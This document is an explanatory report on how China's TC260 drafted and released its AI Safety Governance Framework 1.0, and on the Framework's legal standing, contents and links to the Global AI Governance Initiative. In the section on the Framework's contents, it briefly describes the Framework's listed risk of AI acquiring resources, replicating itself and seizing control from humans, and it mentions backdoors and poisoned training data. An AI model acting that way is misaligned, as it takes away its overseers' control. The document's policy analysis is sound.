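# China's AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0: How It Was Drafted and Released

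## What is the Framework, and what kind of body issued it?

The AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 (人工智能安全治理框架) is a Chinese guidance document on the risks of artificial intelligence. TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published it with an official English translation on 9 September 2024, during the annual China Cybersecurity Week. The Framework sorts the risks of AI into classes, pairs each risk with countermeasures, and advises the people who build, provide and use AI systems. Its stated purpose is to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles for governing AI internationally that Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. Framework 2.0 followed in 2025 and Framework 3.0 in 2026.

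The Framework is not binding, but it may still matter. Its importance depends on what kind of body TC260 is and what can happen to the texts it publishes.

### TC260 and the two bodies above it

TC260's full name is National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity of the Standardization Administration of China. It dates from 15 April 2002, according to UNIDIR's *National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee*, an entry in a United Nations database of cyber policy. China has similar committees for other fields, including workplace safety and government services. Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation's *如何申报国家级 TC 委员*, a guide for prospective members, explains how they work. The Standardization Administration approves the creation of each committee, which is not a legal person. The committee plans, drafts and technically reviews the national and industry standards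 in its field. A national committee has at least 25 members, who come from producers, operators, users, consumers and public-interest bodies. An applicant normally needs a senior professional title, five years of work in the field and an employer's consent. A committee like TC260 is therefore closer to a standing panel of experts than to a ministry.

Accounts differ on whom TC260 answers to. In *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), the state news agency Xinhua links the committee only to the Standardization Administration, which "formed" it. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025), two analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, describe TC260 as an organisation under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the most powerful Chinese regulator of online services, data and AI.

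Both are right. In December 2016 the lawyers Stratford and Luo described the committee as "jointly supervised" by the two administrations. *TC260 Sets Focus Based on President Xi's Recent Cybersecurity Meeting*, published that year by the American industry office USITO, gives the same two affiliations and adds that officials from both administrations had attended a TC260 meeting.

The Standardization Administration controls the formal programme of standards, while the CAC influences policy. Digital Policy Alert's *National Standardisation Administration issued plan for recommended national standards* records, for example, that in July 2025 the Administration authorised a plan to revise nine recommended cybersecurity standards by 1 November 2026, and that TC260 announced the plan, took charge of the projects and assigned them to its working groups. On 12 August 2016, the CAC joined the Standardization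 Administration and the quality-inspection authority in issuing guidelines on cybersecurity standards. According to Mondaq's *China releases guidelines to strengthen cybersecurity standardisation*, TC260 alone was to review, approve and release national standards in the field under these guidelines.

That monopoly has limits. The market regulator and the Standardization Administration issue finished national standards in their own names, and the Ministry of Public Security, rather than TC260, manages the mandatory standard for dedicated cybersecurity products.

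The evidence for the CAC's role in the Framework itself is indirect. Sheehan and Singer write that the CAC "guided" the project, but they are writing about Framework 2.0. The English text of the 2024 version carries only TC260's name and does not mention the CAC. The CAC probably had a role in an AI document from a committee it supervises, but that is an inference from the committee's position.

Some sources call TC260 by its older name, the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee (全国信息安全标准化技术委员会). "Information security" became "cybersecurity" (网络安全) between October 2023 and February 2024, while the number 260 stayed the same. The October 2023 draft of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) has the old name, and the final version of February 2024 has the new one. *China Approved 17 Cybersecurity Standard Projects*,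 by SESEC, a European standardisation office in China, also uses the new name in its report of a notice of 19 February 2024. Some authors kept using the old name for years afterwards, but both names refer to the same body.

### Where the Framework stands among Chinese legal instruments

Chinese cybersecurity rules form a hierarchy. Laws, passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, rank highest. The basic one is the Cybersecurity Law of 2016, whose latest revision took effect on 1 January 2026. Administrative regulations rank next and come from the State Council, China's cabinet. An example is its 2021 regulation on protecting critical information infrastructure. Departmental rules rank below these and come from ministries and regulators such as the CAC, acting alone or together. All three bind the people and companies they cover.

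Technical standards rank lower and work differently. A national standard is either mandatory (its number begins with GB) or recommended (GB/T). According to Xi and Liu (2026), in *The Reference to Standards in Cybersecurity Laws*, a standard gains legal force when a law refers to it, because anyone who must obey the law must then also meet the standard. Three articles of the Cybersecurity Law refer to standards in this way, but only to the "mandatory requirements" of national standards. Xi and Liu's keyword search found 1,488 Chinese standards on cybersecurity and information security, of which only five were mandatory national standards. One of the five, from 2025, sets out how to label AI-generated content, a subject on which TC260 had called for standards in the Framework. Recommended standards gain force mostly through departmental rules, such as a 2007 rule on graded protection of information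 systems that cites several by number.

Technical documents rank lowest. They are guidance texts that TC260 issues by itself, without the procedure or status of a national standard, but they can still have practical weight. One of them, TC260-003, is the final version of the generative AI document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. SESEC describes it as a supporting document for the binding Interim Measures on generative AI. Article 17 of the measures requires a security assessment, and TC260-003 provides the criteria for it.

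The technical document later became the basis for a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University. China's market regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, and the Standardization Administration (SAC) published the standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in April of that year, fourteen months after the technical document. It took effect that November.

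The Framework belongs at this lowest level, and it is a looser text than TC260-003. The English version has no document number, no penalties and no test a company could use to show that it complies. In *China*, an overview for the legal publisher DataGuidance, the Beijing lawyer Zhang classes it as a general risk assessment with guidance for different parties, rather than a law, regulation or national standard. *Governance framework promotes AI security* (Qiu, 2024), a China Daily report, includes comments in which TC260 also presented it as "technical guidance". Some commentary overstates the Framework's force. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), a law firm's summary, describes it as "mandating continuous monitoring", but TC260 wrote only what the parties "should" do.

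The Framework can set the agenda for higher-ranking texts. In January 2025, TC260 released a draft plan of the existing and future technical standards needed to put the Framework into practice. Sheehan and Singer compare Framework 2.0 with another voluntary document, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST, and expect China to turn its version into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster.

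### What the Framework contains

The official English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) is about 27 pages long and begins with four principles. The first is to be inclusive towards innovation and prudent about safety. The second is to identify risks early and adjust measures quickly ("agile governance"). The third is to combine technical and managerial controls, with developers, providers and users each responsible for their part. The fourth is international openness and cooperation.

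The core of the Framework is a list of 26 risks, divided into inherent risks, which come from the technology itself, and risks that arise when people apply it.

| Class | Subclass | Risks | Example of a technical countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models and algorithms | Poor explainability, bias, weak robustness, theft and tampering, unreliable output, adversarial attack | Secure development standards |
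| Inherent | Data | Illegal collection, improper or poisoned training data, poor annotation, leaks | Keeping sensitive data on weapons of mass destruction out of training |
| Inherent | AI systems | Defects and backdoors, insecure computing infrastructure, supply chain disruption | Tracking and repairing flaws in hardware and software |
| In applications | Cyberspace | Harmful content, deception of users, leaks through careless use, cyberattacks, flaws passed on from reused models | Protecting running models from tampering |
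| In applications | Real world | Economic and social harm, crime, misuse of dual-use technology such as weapons knowledge | Removing features open to abuse, tracing end use |
| In applications | Cognitive | "Information cocoons", cognitive warfare | Better detection of AI-generated content |
| In applications | Ethical | Discrimination and a wider "intelligence divide", disruption of the social order, loss of control over AI | Filtering training data, checking outputs |

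Version 1.0 has two classes of risk, as shown in its table of contents, its chapter on risks and its closing table. Zhang and DLA Piper also count two. Some commentary adds a third class, "derivative" risks, which the official text does not have.

The closing table matches every risk to numbered countermeasures, and some of the matches are loose. It matches the use of AI in cyberattacks to a mechanism that protects the model itself from interference, which would do little for the victims of an attack. The last ethical risk is that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, replicate itself and try to seize control from humans. TC260 matches this risk to emergency management and control measures for AI systems in key sectors such as government departments and critical infrastructure.

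The Framework then sets out ten governance measures, addressed jointly to government, industry and researchers. They include labels on AI output, rules on data and personal information, a more diverse supply chain for chips and software, research on explainability, the sharing of information about threats, and work towards an AI governance body within the United Nations framework. The document ends with 35 short guidelines: ten for developers, ten for service providers, nine for users in key sectors and six for the general public. For example, developers should test for bias and be able to return to an earlier version of a product, and users in key sectors should be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident.

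The first governance measure has the most obvious consequences for companies. TC260 proposes to grade AI systems by their features, functions and uses, and to register those that exceed a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity or serve particular industries. Grading would add levels to the Framework, which sorts risks only by kind, whereas the European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by level of risk. Lawyers disagree about whether the proposal would tighten or relax current requirements. DLA Piper describes current Chinese practice as requiring assessment and approval of all AI systems, so a threshold would relax it. Zhang describes current registration as covering only systems with some bearing on public opinion, in which case the proposal would extend it to more systems. The disagreement can't be settled from the text, because the Framework doesn't specify the threshold or list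 the industries.

### "Safety" or "security"

The Chinese title contains the word *anquan* (安全), which can mean either safety or security, so translators have to choose. In a note to its translation of TC260's generative AI requirements, CSET distinguishes "safety", meaning the prevention of accidents and unforeseen problems, from "security", meaning the prevention of deliberate abuse or sabotage. CSET chose "safety" there, although TC260's own English title for the document used "security". Seven months later, TC260 used "safety" in the English title of the Framework but both words in the body, sometimes side by side, as in "safety and security risks".

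Press reports varied in the same way. Xinhua called the Framework a "security governance framework" and China Daily wrote of "AI security", while *China's AI safety governance framework unveiled by TC 260* (2024), from the regulatory news service MLex, used "safety". All three refer to the same document, and the difference in wording does not indicate a difference in content.

The ambiguity can mislead more seriously because "AI safety" in international debate often refers to extreme risks from very capable systems. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, warns that *anquan* covers much more in Chinese policy, from the cybersecurity of models to the control of politically sensitive content. He writes "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear. The Framework's 26 risks are just as broad, and include threats to "ideological security" and foreign export restrictions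 that cut off the supply of chips. Only two, loss of control over AI and the misuse of dual-use technology, deal directly with the catastrophic dangers an English-speaking reader might expect from the title.

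## How did the Global AI Governance Initiative lead to the Framework?

Xi Jinping announced the Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, in his keynote speech at the opening of the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Akin Gump's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a law firm's summary, groups its proposals under development, security and governance. TC260 published the Framework less than eleven months after the speech, citing the Initiative as its reason for writing it. The wording of the two texts supports that account, but little is known about what happened in the months between them.

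### The announcement and the letter to the UN

Two weeks after Xi's speech, the United Kingdom was due to host its AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the risks of advanced AI. The G7 countries were also about to resume their own talks. Huang, then a doctoral student at Oxford, writes in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* that the announcement helped China set the tone. Huang also connects it with Xi's proposal that August for an AI study group within BRICS, a bloc of large emerging economies.

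The Cyberspace Administration of China put its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) on its website in Chinese and English. The commerce ministry reposted the English version on 27 October.

By then China had also taken the text to the United Nations. Its ambassador there, Zhang Jun, sent it to the Secretary-General on 23 October and asked him to circulate it as a General Assembly document, which the UN did a week later. Zhang Jun's *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* lists five agenda items relevant to the text, including sustainable development, the criminal use of information technology and the convention on biological weapons. Zhang offered the text only "for your reference" and did not ask for a vote, so its status as a UN document does not mean that other countries agreed to it. UNCTAD's *Contribution by China* (2025), a submission to a UN commission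 on science and technology, consists of the same text.

### What China proposed

The Initiative consists of a short preamble and eleven proposals, several of which concern relations between countries. China wants suppliers of AI to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they serve, and it opposes the use of AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's affairs. It wants every country, whatever its size or political system, to have an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that hold back other countries' AI. Huang connects these complaints with American efforts to restrict China's semiconductor industry. China also asks major powers to be prudent with military AI, and supports discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

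Other proposals are closer to a regulator's daily work. China calls for a testing system based on risk levels, management by tier and category (分类分级), and "agile governance" (敏捷治理). It also calls on developers to make AI easier to explain and predict, improve their data, and keep AI under human control. Further proposals cover privacy, discrimination, ethical review, and using AI to prevent AI risks.

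In the Initiative's preamble, China asks countries to develop "AI governance frameworks, norms and standards based on broad consensus". The Chinese version, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, uses the term 治理框架 for "governance frameworks", and TC260 later used the same term in the title of its own document. But the preamble refers to frameworks with wide international agreement, and TC260 is a national standards committee, so its Framework could at most be China's contribution to such an agreement.

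Parts of the Initiative predate the speech. The Chinese version introduces this appeal with "we reiterate" (我们重申), where the English has "we call on". Huang finds two related ideas in a paper the foreign ministry submitted in Geneva in November 2022: that rules should suit "national conditions", and that countries should not maliciously obstruct one another's technology. Huang also notes that the English text translates *anquan* as "security", where earlier Chinese statements used "safety".

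### Gao Lin's proposals to TC260

Within two weeks of the Initiative's launch, TC260 opened a Standards Week in Wuhan, where the sessions concentrated on standards for AI security, according to SESEC. About 800 people attended the event, which ran from 1 to 4 November 2023. TC260's director, Zhao Zeliang, called for more work on standards for large language models and generative AI.

Another speaker was Gao Lin, who headed the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau and was also a deputy director of TC260. He therefore held senior posts in both the regulator and the committee that it supervises. Gao proposed four ways to put the Initiative into practice, which SESEC lists:

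- use it as a guide for developing standards
- make it a key part of international cooperation and exchanges
- organise research and discussion about it at major events
- promote it on various platforms and occasions.

Only the first proposal is about writing standards. The other three are mainly about diplomacy and publicity. The first is so general that it could apply to any AI standard TC260 was working on, and SESEC's reports of the week do not mention a plan for a framework. Gao also presented the binding Interim Measures on generative AI, so the Initiative was not the only policy he wanted the committee to follow.

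Gao soon acted on the last proposal himself. On 24 November, he and an industry ministry official briefed Chinese and foreign journalists on the Initiative. Complaining about barriers to the AI supply chain, he asked, "If we cannot develop together, how can we govern together?" The Geopolitechs newsletter article *The Chinese government briefed foreign media on its "Global AI Governance Initiative"* suggests that promoting the Initiative may have become a performance target for several government agencies. If so, officials had a reason to mention it in their next publications.

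### The two texts compared

The Framework clearly draws on the Initiative. Both begin by calling AI "a new area of human development" and list the same six kinds of participant in the same order, from governments to individuals. The table compares their main ideas.

| Idea | In the Initiative | In the Framework |
|---|---|---|
| People-centred AI, AI for good | Two of the eleven proposals | Both phrases in the opening paragraph and again in the advice to developers |
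| Development and security | "Equal emphasis" on both | The same phrase, with innovation as a priority |
| Risk tiers | Tests based on risk levels, management by tier and category | The same, plus registration of some systems |
| Agile governance | A bare mention | A principle: track the technology, adjust measures quickly |
| Joint governance | An invitation to all parties | Separate duties for developers, providers and users |
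| Human control | A duty of developers | Loss of control as a risk, human control as a duty of users in key sectors |
| Sovereignty | Respect for other countries' sovereignty and laws | Protection of "national sovereignty", foreign interference as a risk |
| Supply chain | Opposition to coercive measures | Coercive measures as a risk to supplies |
| UN role | Support for discussions on an institution | Support for building one |
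| Equal right to develop AI | Yes | Absent |
| Opposition to exclusive groups | Yes | Absent |
| Restraint in military AI | Yes | Absent |

In the Framework, TC260 repeats parts of the Initiative almost word for word, including the call for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", the wish to make AI available "under open-source terms", and the aim of increasing "the representation and voice of developing countries". TC260 also warns that certain countries may "maliciously disrupt" the AI supply chain. The Chinese text of the Initiative includes the word "maliciously" (恶意) in the corresponding passage, but the official English translation leaves it out.

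When TC260 released the Framework, Gao said that it had refined and deepened three of the Initiative's concepts: tiered classification, agile governance and shared governance. MLex's *Update to China's AI framework* (2024) reports this remark and his description of the Framework as one of the year's "landmark achievements" in the government's AI work. Gao was praising his own committee's work, but his claim can be checked by comparing the Initiative with the Framework.

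The Framework builds on the Initiative most clearly in shared governance. The Initiative only welcomes participation by everyone from governments to individuals, while the Framework assigns specific tasks. For example, a service provider should report security incidents to the authorities and check the developer's statement of responsibility, so that responsibility can be traced back through any models the developer reused.

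The Framework also makes the idea of agile governance somewhat more concrete. TC260 includes it among the Framework's principles and invites others to help refine the document. The new versions in 2025 and 2026 are consistent with this intention to refine it.

The claim is weakest for tiered classification. Framework 1.0 repeats the Initiative's request for tiers and proposes registering powerful systems, but it does not define any tiers. TC260 did not publish a scheme for grading risks until Framework 2.0. Sheehan and Singer report that the scheme considers a system's level of intelligence, what people use it for and the scale of that use. Ten days after publishing Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks.

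TC260 also developed some ideas from the Initiative that Gao did not mention. The Initiative names four grounds of discrimination to avoid: ethnicity, belief, nationality and gender. The Framework adds region, age, occupation and health. The Initiative's call for traceable AI became a proposal in the Framework to identify public AI services with digital certificates and label their output.

TC260 kept much of the Initiative's diplomatic content in the Framework but gave it a more domestic purpose. In the Initiative, sovereignty mostly means that AI suppliers should respect the countries they serve, while in the Framework's principles it means safeguarding "national sovereignty, security and development interests". The Framework retains the respect for foreign law as practical advice that developers check the legal requirements of their target markets. The Initiative objects to foreign export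 restrictions, whereas the Framework treats them as a supply risk and proposes a wider choice of suppliers and joint development of chips and software. TC260 also tells Chinese suppliers to comply with export controls when they provide models abroad.

The Framework also includes a role for the UN. Besides supporting a UN institution, TC260 wants more cooperation through APEC, the G20, BRICS and the Belt and Road countries. Version 1.0 already names these forums, although Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* treats the call to work through such forums as an advance made in Framework 2.0. TC260 also proposes to study an "AI safety governance alliance", which is not in the Initiative. It did leave out three narrower points: the equal right to develop AI, the opposition to exclusive groups and the request for restraint in military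 AI. These are demands on governments, so they have little use in a document for developers and users.

Much of the Framework's technical content does not come from the Initiative. For example, the Initiative does not mention poisoned training data, AI help with biological weapons, or the effect of AI on employment. TC260 must have taken these risks from elsewhere, probably from its own work on cybersecurity and generative AI.

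### How much the citation proves

Chinese agencies also cited the Initiative in other documents. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued one of them, the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System*, jointly with the CAC, the Standardization Administration and the state planning commission. This plan for AI standards is dated 5 June 2024, three months before the Framework came out. Its opening sentence lists several purposes, including carrying out the leadership's instructions on accelerating AI development and putting the Initiative into practice.

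Such a citation can mean little, because China probably didn't need a diplomatic statement about AI governance to write most of the standards in the plan. Safety and governance make up only one of the plan's seven areas, and it also lists standards for chips, smart sensors, robots and factories. The four bodies wanted more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026, over 1,000 companies promoting them, and Chinese participation in at least 20 international standards. The plan's guiding principles are innovation, practical application, cooperation within the industry and openness to other countries.

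The Chinese original, MIIT's *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南（2024版）* (2024), uses the phrase 贯彻落实 ("implement") for the Initiative. The official notice on Framework 3.0, which appears in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), uses the same phrase to explain why TC260 issued the first two versions. According to SESEC, TC260 also presented its January 2025 draft system of AI safety standards as a response to the Initiative. By then, citing the Initiative had become a standard way to introduce a Chinese document on AI standards.

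Naming the Initiative is not compulsory, however. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) presents the new version as a response to recent advances in AI and the risks they bring, and does not mention the Initiative. The principles that follow still contain the Initiative's phrase about "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security". A shared slogan, like a citation, is therefore weak evidence of a link. The better evidence for the 2024 Framework is that it borrows from the Initiative throughout, including in specific risks and measures where a drafter had no need to quote it.

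The borrowing does not explain why the drafters began, and no dated order to draft the Framework has been found. The closest candidate is TC260's work plan for 2024, which its members approved on 2 April and the committee released on 7 April. SESEC's *TC260 Announced Key Working Points in 2024* lists among the plan's tasks a better system of standards for generative AI, as well as research reports and white papers on new technologies and future security risks. The Framework would fit that description, but the description is too broad to show that the plan called for it.

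Official accounts published after the release do not supply the missing details. China Daily (2024) reported that TC260 researched and developed the Framework "as part of" the Initiative, but did not give a start date or name anyone who had requested it. The CAC's notice on Framework 2.0 in 2025 and the notice on Framework 3.0 a year later repeat that TC260 issued version 1.0 to implement the Initiative. Both notices come from the bodies responsible for the document, so they confirm the official explanation but are not independent evidence for it.

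TC260 also had its own reasons to write about AI risks. It was already drafting safety requirements for generative AI in the month of Xi's speech. The committee might well have produced a general document on AI risks without the Initiative, though probably with less about the UN, developing countries and coercive trade measures. Work on the Framework could have started after Gao's speech in Wuhan, under the plan of April 2024, or even before Xi announced the Initiative. The last seems the least likely, because the drafters would have had to add the Initiative's language to many parts of an existing text.

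## Who drafted the Framework?

TC260 did not name the people who worked the Initiative's language into the Framework. The official text has TC260's name and the date, September 2024, on its cover, and the principles come right after the table of contents. It ends with the table of risks and countermeasures, and has no list of drafters, preface about the work or acknowledgements. The committee often writes as "we" ("we propose", "we encourage") but does not explain who that includes.

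Press reports from the week of the release add little. Xinhua mentioned only TC260, as the issuer. Qiu, relaying the committee's own account in China Daily, said TC260 both wrote and published the Framework. But the committee's members have jobs elsewhere, so the drafters could have been a few of those members, one of its working groups, or outsiders it recruited.

Many of the Framework's guidelines are ordinary cybersecurity advice. It tells users in key sectors to choose strong passwords, turn on multi-factor authentication and plan how to back up and recover their data. TC260 also calls for emergency plans and drills for AI incidents. Specialists in network security probably wrote these parts. The Framework also covers copyright, ethical review and the training of experts in brain-computer interfaces, so people from other fields may have contributed, or the drafters may have read widely.

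### The drafters of the February 2024 document

Seven months before the Framework, TC260 did publish a full list of drafters for TC260-003, its technical document on the safety of generative AI services. The list has 35 organisations and 60 individuals.

Seventeen of the organisations are companies. They include developers of large models (Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Zhipu AI, Baichuan AI, SenseTime and iFlytek), the chip designer Enflame, the telecoms operators China Mobile and China Unicom, the security firm Topsec and the property platform Beike. Eight are universities, including Tsinghua, Fudan and Zhejiang, and four are research institutes or laboratories, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The other six are state technical bodies, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

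The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a state institute for technical standards, is first on the list, followed by CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency response centre. Chinese standards normally name the lead drafting organisation first, so CESI probably did most to organise the work. The list gives no affiliations for the 60 individuals, but some are well known in Chinese AI policy, such as the legal scholar Zhang Linghan and the cybersecurity professor Hong Yanqing.

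Companies therefore helped write the criteria for judging their own services. TC260 intended the document for providers that assess themselves and for authorities that check them. Engineers at Baidu or Alibaba know which tests are feasible, but they have a reason to prefer tests their products can pass. The list does not show how the drafters dealt with that conflict of interest, or how much each drafter wrote.

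TC260 did the same for GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard that was developed from the document. It again listed CESI and CNCERT/CC first, followed by many of the same universities and companies. Lenovo, Peking University and the short-video company Kuaishou were new to the list.

The February list is the best available evidence of which experts TC260 could call on in 2024. They had just worked on a similar subject in TC260-003, which covers more than 30 specific risks. These include algorithmic bias, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement, all three of which also appear in the Framework. The final version of TC260-003 added a requirement to the October 2023 draft to assess the supply chain behind a model's hardware and software, which the Framework also addresses.

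Some of the February drafters may well have worked on the Framework, but the overlap in content does not prove it, because TC260 could have reused its own earlier text without their help. No known source connects any of the 35 organisations with the drafting of version 1.0. The closest is Qiu's article, which includes a comment from Liu Hui, a vice-president of Topsec, but the comment is about using AI to detect cyber threats, not about how TC260 wrote the Framework.

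TC260 has not explained why it published no list of drafters with the Framework. The format may be part of the reason. TC260-003 is laid out as a standard, with a preface that names the drafters, while the Framework looks more like a policy paper. But format can't be the whole reason, because the later versions of the Framework also look like policy papers and do have acknowledgements.

### What Geopolitechs reported

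The only known description of the drafting process is a sentence in the newsletter Geopolitechs. It says that TC260 led the work, gathered views from across the AI community and aimed for consensus, so that the Framework would be practical and the industry would accept it. Geopolitechs also says that the CAC "orchestrated" the release.

This is plausible. It fits the way TC260 drafted its February document, and the newsletter's author follows Chinese AI policy closely enough to have published an analysis of the Framework on the day it came out. But the sentence comes from an article about Framework 2.0, published a year later. Geopolitechs gives no source for it, names no one TC260 consulted, and doesn't explain how the consultation worked. It also wrongly attributes a third class of risk to version 1.0. The author may have spoken to people involved, or may have inferred the process from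 how TC260 usually works, in which case the sentence adds nothing to what the February list already suggests.

No public draft of the Framework has surfaced, so there was probably no public consultation. By contrast, TC260 published a draft of its generative AI requirements in October 2023, and SESEC reports that it took public comments on its draft system of AI safety standards for almost four weeks in early 2025. If TC260 did gather views on the Framework, it probably invited selected organisations to give them privately. The invitation in version 1.0 to help refine the document concerns only later changes.

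There is also little evidence that the CAC helped draft the Framework. Geopolitechs credits it with arranging the release, SESEC describes the Framework as "endorsed by CAC", and MLex reports the praise from the CAC's Gao Lin. The CAC could have done all this without taking part in the drafting.

Geopolitechs does suggest a motive for deeper CAC involvement. In the newsletter's view, the CAC has avoided new binding laws since its rules on generative AI, and keeps its influence through TC260's technical expertise and yearly updates to the Framework. This interpretation concerns the CAC's position in 2025 and may also fit 2024, when those rules were already in force, but Geopolitechs offers no evidence that the CAC commissioned version 1.0 for this purpose.

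### Who organised Frameworks 2.0 and 3.0

Officials gave more information about who drafted the later versions. In its notice on Framework 2.0, translated by Geopolitechs, the CAC announced that CNCERT/CC had organised AI institutions, research institutes and companies to write the text together under the CAC's guidance. The CAC classed the text as a TC260 technical document. *New AI safety governance framework unveiled* (Jiang, 2025) gives the same account of the drafting, based on the CAC's news release. A CNCERT/CC official explained the new version in that release, whereas TC260 had presented Framework 1.0 in 2024.

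Framework 2.0 also has an acknowledgements section. Sheehan and Singer report that it lists influential technical organisations close to the government, leading research laboratories, universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. They describe the project as a coalition of many of China's leading experts on AI policy, evaluation and standards.

TC260 organised the drafting of Framework 3.0. According to the official notice in Xinhua, it worked with the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technology centre, and other institutes and companies. The CAC again provided guidance. TC260 gives the same account in the document's preface but doesn't name the academy or the centre. Both the Chinese and English texts include acknowledgements after the appendices.

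| Version | Guiding body | Organiser of the drafting | Participants named in the sources | Acknowledgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | None named | TC260, according to Qiu and Geopolitechs | None | No |
| 2.0 (2025) | CAC | CNCERT/CC | Alibaba and Huawei, among others | Yes |
| 3.0 (2026) | CAC | TC260 | China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technology centre | Yes |

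Staff of the two bodies behind Framework 3.0 also explained it in public. In a state television report, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, CCTV News (2026) interviewed Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the data and technology centre. Wang said that China still needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak AI safety guardrails. Li Yangchun, from the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Li also used the image, from the Framework's principles, of governance that runs alongside the technology (随行伴跑).

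Both officials evidently knew the text well, which fits the official account, but neither described what their organisation had contributed. An interview alone is weak evidence of drafting, because the same report also includes Tang Ning, from a cybersecurity industry alliance that the notice does not mention.

### Why the later lists do not identify the drafters of 2024

Some of the later participants, such as Alibaba and Huawei, may also have worked on version 1.0, since Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud were both on the February 2024 list. But this is uncertain, because CNCERT/CC organised the work in 2025 and may have chosen different partners from those TC260 chose.

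The subject matter also changed. Framework 2.0 added material on open-source models, the effects of AI on employment and the grading of risks. Framework 3.0 covers robots and has an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The organisers may have recruited new people for these subjects. The CAC also wrote in its 2025 notice that version 1.0 had attracted wide attention in China and abroad, which gave organisations a reason to join that they had lacked in 2024.

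TC260 has many organisations to choose from, so it could have assembled quite different teams for different projects. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended a meeting of TC260's working group on AI safety standards in May 2026 and discussed 16 proposed national standards. The word "acknowledgements" is also vaguer than "drafters", since an organisation might be acknowledged for commenting on a draft or lending an expert.

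Some experts appear repeatedly in connection with TC260's work on AI. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes commentaries on Framework 2.0 by Hong Yanqing, of the Beijing Institute of Technology, and Wang Yingchun, of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Wang's commentary appeared on the CAC's website. Hong was one of the 60 people who drafted TC260-003, and Wang's laboratory was one of the 35 organisations involved. Hong is therefore a natural candidate to have contributed to version 1.0, but commenting publicly on version 2.0 is not evidence of having drafted the original.

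TC260's name on a version does not prove that the committee ran the drafting. The notice on Framework 3.0 credits TC260 with releasing both earlier versions and does not mention CNCERT/CC, which organised the drafting of Framework 2.0. CNCERT/CC could have done much of the work in 2024 as well, since it was already prominent among the February drafters. However, the CAC had the chance to credit it with version 1.0 in the 2025 notice and did not. Together with Qiu's report, this makes TC260 the most likely organiser of version 1.0.

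The Framework's organiser has changed between versions, which suggests that it has no permanent drafting team. CNCERT/CC led one version and TC260 led the next, and the CAC guided both. CNCERT/CC is under the CAC, as is the data and technology centre that worked on Framework 3.0. The CAC has probably decided who does the work since at least 2025.

In 2024, TC260 may have been carrying out an assignment from its supervisor, the CAC. Or it may have started the project on its own, with the CAC taking a closer interest once the project had succeeded. An assignment seems somewhat more likely, because Gao had asked TC260 in Wuhan to use the Initiative as a guide for its standards. But TC260 already had AI safety on its agenda and could have acted on that request without further orders.

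## How was the Framework released, and how was it received?

TC260 released the Framework at China Cybersecurity Week, a public campaign with a trade expo, job fairs and school visits. Its hosts include the CAC, the Communist Party's Publicity Department and the Ministry of Education. The main events of 2024 took place in the southern city of Guangzhou.

### The release in Guangzhou

The opening ceremony of Cybersecurity Week was on Sunday 8 September, according to Xinhua's *China launches Cybersecurity Week with focus on people* (2024). TC260 released the Framework the next day at the main forum. This was probably the summit described in the Hong Kong government's *Commissioner for Digital Policy attends Cybersecurity Technology Summit* (2024), since Xinhua's *China Cybersecurity Week to open on Sept. 9* (2024) had announced that the main forum would focus on cybersecurity technology. The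 summit met that Monday in Nansha, a district of Guangzhou, and was also a conference for the region around Hong Kong and Macao. Hong Kong's commissioner, Tony Wong, spoke there about his government's cybersecurity work.

The text went online the same day. The URL of TC260's download page contains what looks like a timestamp of 10:28 that morning. MLex published a notice just after 1 p.m. Beijing time, with statements in Chinese and English attached. The CAC also posted the Framework on its website, with the full English text. TC260 must therefore have prepared the translation before the forum.

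No known account names the person who presented the document. The only official reporters named was Gao Lin, the CAC bureau head. MLex's *China introduces key management regimes in governance framework for AI safety* (2024) reports that he praised the Framework as one of the year's "landmark achievements", but doesn't say whether he was speaking at the forum.

TC260 was more restrained. It told Qiu that the Framework was a "significant step" towards getting all of society to work together on AI security. An unnamed TC260 official similarly told Xinhua that the Framework would encourage public participation and help create a safe and fair environment for AI. Both comments are mainly about China. Qiu also predicted that the Framework would contribute to a "globally recognized" system of AI governance, but did not attribute this prediction to TC260.

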